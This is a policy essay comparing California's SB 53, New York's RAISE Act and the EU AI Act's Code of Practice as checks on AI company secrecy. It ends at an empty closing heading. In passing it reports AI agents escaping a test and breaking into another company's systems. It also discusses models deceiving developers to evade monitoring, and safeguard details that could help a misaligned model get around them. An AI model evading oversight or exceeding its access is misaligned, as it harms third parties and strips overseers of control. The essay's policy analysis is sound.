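# Mandatory transparency laws as a counterweight to secrecy at frontier AI companies

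## Company secrecy, state secrecy and the origin of the disclosure laws

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three laws now require them to disclose how they manage severe risks from those models: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the European Union's AI Act. Companies must publish some of this information and give some of it only to officials, who must keep it confidential.

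The two state laws apply to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model learns from a broad range of data and can do many different tasks. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also have over $500 million in annual revenue. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

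### What the companies know and outsiders do not

Outsiders learn most of what they know about an AI model after its release, when customers report faults, academics test it, and journalists and rivals compare it with other models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, gets no such outside scrutiny, so regulators and the public depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Companies also tend to run these models with fewer restraints. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. They contrast the oversight of internal AI use with that of nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site.

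Outsiders cannot easily judge how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources also said that people inside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These anonymous accounts cannot establish the size of the gap, but there is public evidence that it exists: an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

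*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but it fits what Mills reported eight months later.

When a company releases a system, it usually tells the public something about what the system can do, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that nobody outside can tell whether internal systems go through the same assessment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions that a developer should answer about the models it uses internally. These include what share of the computing power spent on running models goes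 to internal ones, how long they work without a human steering them, what proportion of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors. They observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies which facts of this kind a company has to disclose. They also concede that disclosure carries a risk, since details of safeguards could help an adversary, or a misaligned model, get around them.

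Training methods are the industry's oldest secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, because the team rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But part of it came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The paper also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This makes even published test results hard to interpret, because a model that has already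 seen the questions will do well on them.

Outsiders also know little about the companies' security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists protections for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. For several of these protections, such as insider-threat detection and access controls, outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used them. When a security incident occurs, the company is normally the first to know and may be the only one. When OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) escaped a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had let in, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

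### Trade secrecy and classification

A company that keeps information to itself usually relies on trade secrecy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to register it or ask permission. Governments can classify information, which formally restricts it to people who have clearance and need it, and is backed by legal penalties. American officials sort most classified information into three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to the damage they would expect from its release.

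| | Trade secrecy | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The company that owns the information | A government official with authority to classify |
| What it protects | Information with commercial value, such as a training method or a data source | Information whose release could damage national security |
| Who may see it | Anyone the company admits, usually under a confidentiality agreement | People with a security clearance who need that information for their work |
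| What happens to someone who reveals it | Dismissal or a civil suit; prosecution in cases of theft | Loss of clearance and possible prosecution and prison |

For disclosure laws, the most important difference between trade secrets and classified information is who can decide to release them. A company can give up a trade secret whenever it likes, and a rival that works out the same method independently may use it freely. A legislature can also order the company, within limits, to publish information it would rather keep secret. Neither the company nor a state legislature has the power to release information the federal government has classified.

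In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information (KSL, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. If the material had been classified, they could have been prosecuted for the same conduct.

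### Classification-like practice inside companies

Companies can copy the methods of state secrecy without its legal force. They divide projects into compartments, let employees see only what their own work requires ("need to know"), and vet staff for security risks. OpenAI is the best-documented case. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", under which employees may work only on projects for which they have clearance. During the development of the model later released as o1, codenamed Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks, and quotes an insider who said of the early restrictions that "you either had everything or nothing". Later, according to the same insider, more people were "read in", a term used by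 intelligence agencies, on particular matters and kept out of others.

By late 2026 the practice had spread to the companies' buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI, and a Meta laboratory in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own employees. All three accounts relay the Financial Times, which relied partly on unnamed people, so they are closer to one source than three. The companies have not disowned the reporting, however. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and OpenAI called the protection of its technology "a matter of national importance".

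There are good reasons for these measures. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and The Decoder connects OpenAI's changes to accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its systems on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But compartments that keep out spies also keep out the company's own safety researchers, who cannot object to a project they have never heard of. These compartments are company policy rather than classification, so management could remove them at any time.

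### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what companies publish about severe risks appears in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's written rules for assessing and limiting those risks across its models. The term is "frontier AI framework" in California and New York law and "Safety and Security Framework" in the EU's code. A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is a report on one model's test results and safeguards, normally published at release. The state laws require a "transparency report" with each release, which a company may publish as part of the system card.

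The core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises specific safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. In early 2025, one such threshold in Anthropic's framework was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed "ASL-3" safeguards, which combine stronger protection against theft of the model's weights with measures to block weapons-related misuse.

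Bommasani and colleagues trace what happened next through Anthropic's system cards. In February 2025 the company wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Outsiders could follow the rule, the warning and the decision in public documents, but they had to trust Anthropic's account of the tests. The company had also written the rule itself and could change it.

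### How voluntary frameworks became legal duties

These frameworks spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, promising to publish such frameworks. The commitments called for public transparency, with further detail for trusted actors such as the companies' home governments. The later laws also separate public from confidential disclosure. A company that broke its promise faced embarrassment but no legal penalty.

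California's legislature tried to go much further in the same year. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to a summary by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, including the means to shut a model down completely, and to assess before deployment whether it could cause critical harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required yearly outside audits, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for a repeat. Under its disclosure rules, the public and the state's Attorney General would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General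 could have asked for the full ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he asked for rules based more firmly on evidence. Eight members of Congress from California had already written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical".

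That word looks worse now, but whether the veto was a mistake is still in dispute. After the Hugging Face breach, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna argued for federal rules instead. Wiener's claim about his own bill is untested because the bill never became law. SB 1047 would, however, have required outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

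When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to work out what California should do. Their working group published the California Report in June 2025. It endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more and independent parties would be able to check what they published. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around the report. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a way to "codify" the voluntary commitments and so put all large developers on an equal footing.

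According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers responded to the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment matters more for secrecy. An earlier version required companies to publicly disclose their risk assessments of models in internal use, which are the models outsiders know least about. The amended bill instead required companies to send summaries of these assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must still publish their procedures for handling such risks, but only the state sees a summary of the findings.

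Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which began as a bill by Assemblyman Alex Bores, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU reached a similar result through a broad law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, set broad duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, spells out what those duties mean in practice, and the duties began to apply on 2 August. Providers may follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories that build the most capable models must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, a detailed risk file on each one, called a Model Report.

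These laws reduce company secrecy only if outsiders learn things that companies would otherwise have withheld. A duty to publish what the leading companies were already publishing adds legal force but little new information. A public framework might also make it harder for a government to close off the field through classification, because citizens would have come to expect access to certain information. But it might equally survive as a thin public document while the body of restricted knowledge grows, since SB 53 itself allows companies to redact what they publish to protect national security.

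## What California and New York require companies to disclose

California and New York regulate frontier developers mainly by requiring them to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Neither state sets a standard for how safe a model must be. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which New York later copied in large part, each company decides which capabilities count as dangerous, where to set the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. According to the bill's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but legislators made disclosure mandatory because some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

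The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define narrowly. The 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The laws do not cover discrimination by a model or damage to its users' mental health.

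### What California makes companies publish

A large frontier developer must post a safety framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards that fit the results of those assessments;
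4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and test the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
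9. governing itself so that staff carry out all of this;
10. assessing and managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Outsiders previously knew least about the seventh and tenth subjects. But the law only requires a company to describe its "approach" to each, and does not specify how much detail to give. For instance, a company must explain its approach to outside testing but does not have to hire outside testers.

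Companies have a legal duty to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company then releases a model that no outsider has checked. This would have been embarrassing in 2025, but since January 2026 it has violated state law, and the Attorney General can sue. A rival that never made the promise could release the same model without outside testing and break no rule, so company lawyers have a reason to keep promises few and general.

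Companies can also weaken a promise they have already made. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore work for up to a month under rules that the public has not seen. The Act does not define "material" or set a test for the justification. Even so, outsiders can compare successive versions and read a stated reason for each material change, which the voluntary commitments did not guarantee.

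The second public document is the transparency report, which a company must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A product page would normally contain most of this. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else they did to follow the framework.

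A company has to publish the report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A sale to a handful of chosen customers would therefore count. Internal use would not, since it involves no third party, and the Act also excludes access that a company gives mainly so that someone else can help develop or evaluate the model. That exclusion is sensible because it lets outsiders test a model before the company has to publish anything. Together, though, the two gaps would let a company use its strongest model internally for a year, and have outsiders test it, without ever publishing a report on it.

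The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It applies to any such statement, including one in a blog post or press release, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

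### What goes only to California officials

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The Act does not set a minimum number of assessments or specify what a summary must contain. It also gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or make a company stop using a model.

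The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

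The first three all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, this Act would not require the company to report the theft, even though it might be the most serious security failure in the company's history. A near miss qualifies only if the model deceived its developer. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

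A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to cover the cause or what the company did afterwards. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

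The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through public-records requests. Instead, starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Because the law covers few companies and defines incidents narrowly, some of these reports may cover few incidents.

The table sorts SB 53's duties by who gets to see the result.

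| Who sees it | What the company must do | Which frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Publish a safety framework on the ten subjects | Large |
| The public | Publish material changes to it, with a justification, within 30 days | Large |
| The public | Publish basic facts about a model by the time of release | All |
| The public | Add summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluation and other steps taken | Large |
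| The public | Describe and justify redactions, as far as the reasons for them allow | All |
| A state office | Send summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large |
| A state office | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All |
| Police or another suitable authority | Disclose incidents that pose an imminent danger to life within 24 hours | All |
| Nobody outside the company | Carry out the framework and review it every year | Large |
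| Nobody outside the company | Keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years | All |
| Nobody outside the company | Tell safety staff about their whistleblower rights | All |
| Nobody outside the company | Run an anonymous channel for safety staff to raise concerns | Large |

The ban on misleading statements is missing from the table because it applies whoever the audience is.

Employees can sue over breaches of SB 53's whistleblower rules, but only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties when a company fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes misleading statements or breaches its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the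 law but faces no fine under SB 53.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakness to lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments that removed audits and cut the top penalty are consistent with that explanation.

### Who can blow the whistle in California

Officials see only what companies send them, so SB 53 also protects some employees who might know what a company has left out. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a concern, or punish one who does. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

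Employees who qualify have strong protection. An employee who sues has to show that reporting a concern contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins and order temporary relief while the case continues. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter, except anyone the employee has accused.

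Few people qualify for the Act's whistleblower protections. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models and finds falsified test results probably falls outside the definition, as does an independent contractor. Secrecy within AI companies makes this worse, because when a company keeps a project from its own safety researchers, the Act does not protect the people who know about the danger.

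"Illusion" is too strong a word, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. But SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a company can take a serious risk without breaking the law. When the conduct is dangerous but legal, SB 53 protects only covered employees who report it.

SB 53 also protects employees' disclosures only when they go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Disclosures to journalists and outside researchers are not protected. If the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 did share material with an outside safety organisation, as the Wall Street Journal reported, this part of the law would not have protected them.

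### How New York rewrote its law

The bill New York's legislature first passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was much closer to a safety standard than anything in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

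The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the original article. It keeps the Act's name and the basic duty to have a safety plan, and takes most of the remaining text from SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The two states' framework and transparency-report duties are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. If a court took those words seriously, a vague framework that satisfied California could fall short in New York.

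Besides the ban on deployment, several other parts of the original disappeared:

- **Coverage by spending.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a law for developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power. The heavier duties now depend on revenue, so a well-funded company that trains huge models but sells little escapes them.
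- **Larger fines.** Earlier versions started at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.
- **The Attorney General's access to the full safety plan.** Under the original bill, companies would have published a redacted version while the Attorney General could read the rest, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text obliges companies to keep the unredacted version but gives no official an express right to see it.
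- **A longer list of incidents.** A summary in the National Law Review, written before the amendment, includes the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. The same summary mentions a ban on misleading omissions and protection for employees who report serious risks. The final Act has neither.

New York's law still differs from California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some of the remaining provisions as "a marked departure."

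| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three-monthly, or a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Three-monthly, or a schedule to which the office agrees |
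| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | Broad, including extra reporting and publication duties |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for covered employees | None |

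New York's power to make rules could matter more than its 72-hour deadline. The deadline has attracted the most attention, but it applies to the same narrow set of incidents as California's 15-day deadline. New York's office may consider requiring companies to provide further information after an incident, or to send it their frameworks directly, and could do so without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power over frontier developers. New York's office is also part of a department that, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

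New York officials can also share more of what they receive. California's Act allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other parts of government, while New York's expressly allows its office to pass on the internal-use summaries as well. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would let more officials learn about unreleased models but would not inform the public.

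A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that gives its business names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The office that supervises these developers must publish a list of those that have filed, which is the one new fact that registration makes public. In California, outsiders have to work out which companies the law covers from revenue and from computing figures that the companies often withhold. New York's large developers share the cost of the office, which can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.

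New York has been setting up this system only in the last few months. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). He is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Spangler also reports that Attorney General Letitia James had just publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which gives them somewhere to send information even though the Act itself does not protect them.

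DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, unless the federal government overrides the state's law first.

### Audits in Illinois

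Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the audits begin in 2028. The audits address a weakness in the California and New York laws, under which companies write nearly everything that officials and the public read about them. California may follow Illinois. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asks experts to consider independent audits and a means of shutting models down, but it does not yet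 require a shutdown mechanism, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

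## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require

The European Union obtains far more information about frontier models than California or New York does, but nearly all of it goes to a regulator, the AI Office, and stays there. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. An American developer that sells in Europe may therefore have to show the AI Office material that it doesn't have to show officials in California or New York.

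### Duties for all general-purpose models

The Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and adds heavier ones for the most advanced. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text of the basic duties, which serve three audiences:

- The AI Office and national authorities can ask for technical documentation, which covers how the company trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations.
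- Businesses that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, for example, needs to know where that model is unreliable.
- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content that the company used for training, written on a template from the AI Office.

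Companies also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect works whose owners have reserved their rights.

The training summary is the only document that Article 53 makes companies publish. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a similar document. The summary covers training data, one of the subjects on which the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies most secretive. But outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a model is from a list of its training sources.

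Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to give the documentation to officials or businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 55* covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such harm may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it is much broader than the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk.

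Under the *EU AI Act*, a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of the company's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York. The Commission can add other models based on their tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

Companies must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, adds that companies must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, so officials should hear about it before the public does.

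The duty to mitigate risk has no counterpart in SB 53.

### The Code of Practice and the safety framework

The Code of Practice details these duties in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help any provider meet Article 53, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

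The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. California's definition does not include manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

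Measure 1.1 sets out what goes into the safety framework. As in California, the company sets its own thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". But the tiers must be measurable, and for each risk at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company must justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that crosses the next tier, and state its assumptions. A regulator who knows that a company expects a model capable of serious cyberattacks within nine months can prepare for it. California requires no such forecast, so an outsider reading a Californian framework learns only what the company plans to do once the model exists.

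The framework must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the company's decisions to develop, release or use a model. If a national security agency had a say in whether a model went on sale, the AI Office should at least learn that such a process exists.

Measure 1.2 requires the company to put the framework into practice. The company must run light tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as whenever training passes a certain amount of computation, and carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced them. The company makes this judgment itself but must defend it to the AI Office.

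Under Measure 1.3, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if something undermines it, such as a serious incident or a near miss. The review must record every time the company failed to follow its own framework, and why. SB 53 punishes such failures but does not require a company to record them. The Code does not require companies to send this review to the AI Office automatically, but they must keep evidence of their key decisions and produce it on request.

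Measure 1.4 entitles the AI Office to receive the unredacted framework, and each update, within five business days of the company approving it. Officials in California and New York have no such express right.

### The Model Report

The Code of Practice differs most from the state laws in Measures 7.1 to 7.7, which require a Model Report before a model goes on the market.

| | Californian transparency report (large developers) | EU Model Report |
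| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| The model | Release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses | Also its architecture, training method and data, system prompt and different versions |
| Risk assessment | A summary and the results | Risk estimates with and without safeguards, and a detailed justification for accepting the risk |
| Test evidence | Nothing beyond the summary | All relevant results, the methods and scoring, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
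| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their reports, where available, or a justification for using none |
| Security | Nothing specific | Every measure in place and the attackers it should stop |
| Plans | Nothing | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| Updates | A new report for a new or substantially modified model | At least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

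Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon and finds that the model falls below the company's threshold. In California, the company could publish a paragraph reporting the test and the result. The EU's AI Office would receive the scores, the tasks, and a comparison with human performance where one exists. It would also receive an account of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, which matters because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

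The random samples let officials read what the model did, and the company cannot pick the most reassuring ones. But if a model misbehaves in one test run out of a hundred, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including such a run. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to include any run that materially affects their understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger set.

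The company has to explain, when it justifies accepting the risk, what safety margin it left and under what conditions its argument would no longer hold. For example, if the argument depends on the model having no internet access, the company should say so, and it would have to update the report if it later gave the model access.

Some of what the company must report is among the industry's most valuable secrets. It must describe in general terms the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it will use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how later versions may differ in capability. Measure 7.5 also requires it to report anything that materially changes the risks, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. No company would willingly publish all this for its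 rivals to read, but the AI Office can ask for it because the Act binds the Office to confidentiality.

The Model Report must also cover how the company has used the model itself, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues wanted developers to disclose about internal use. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market, which leaves much the same gap for internal use as in California. The gap is only partial, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as covered if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is less clear whether use in pure research is covered, because the Act exempts research activities and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption goes.

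The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires, but it can launch without the Office's approval. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must include the justification for accepting the risk but can omit the test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before officials see them.

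### Serious incidents

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where relevant. They run from the day the company learns that its model played a part in the incident, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights by a thief or by the model itself;
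- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was a cause. The incidents it must report within five days include thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, which SB 53 leaves out. A near miss does not require an incident report in the EU, but it can oblige the company to reassess its framework and update its Model Report.

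The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis, which California does not require.

### What the public gets to see

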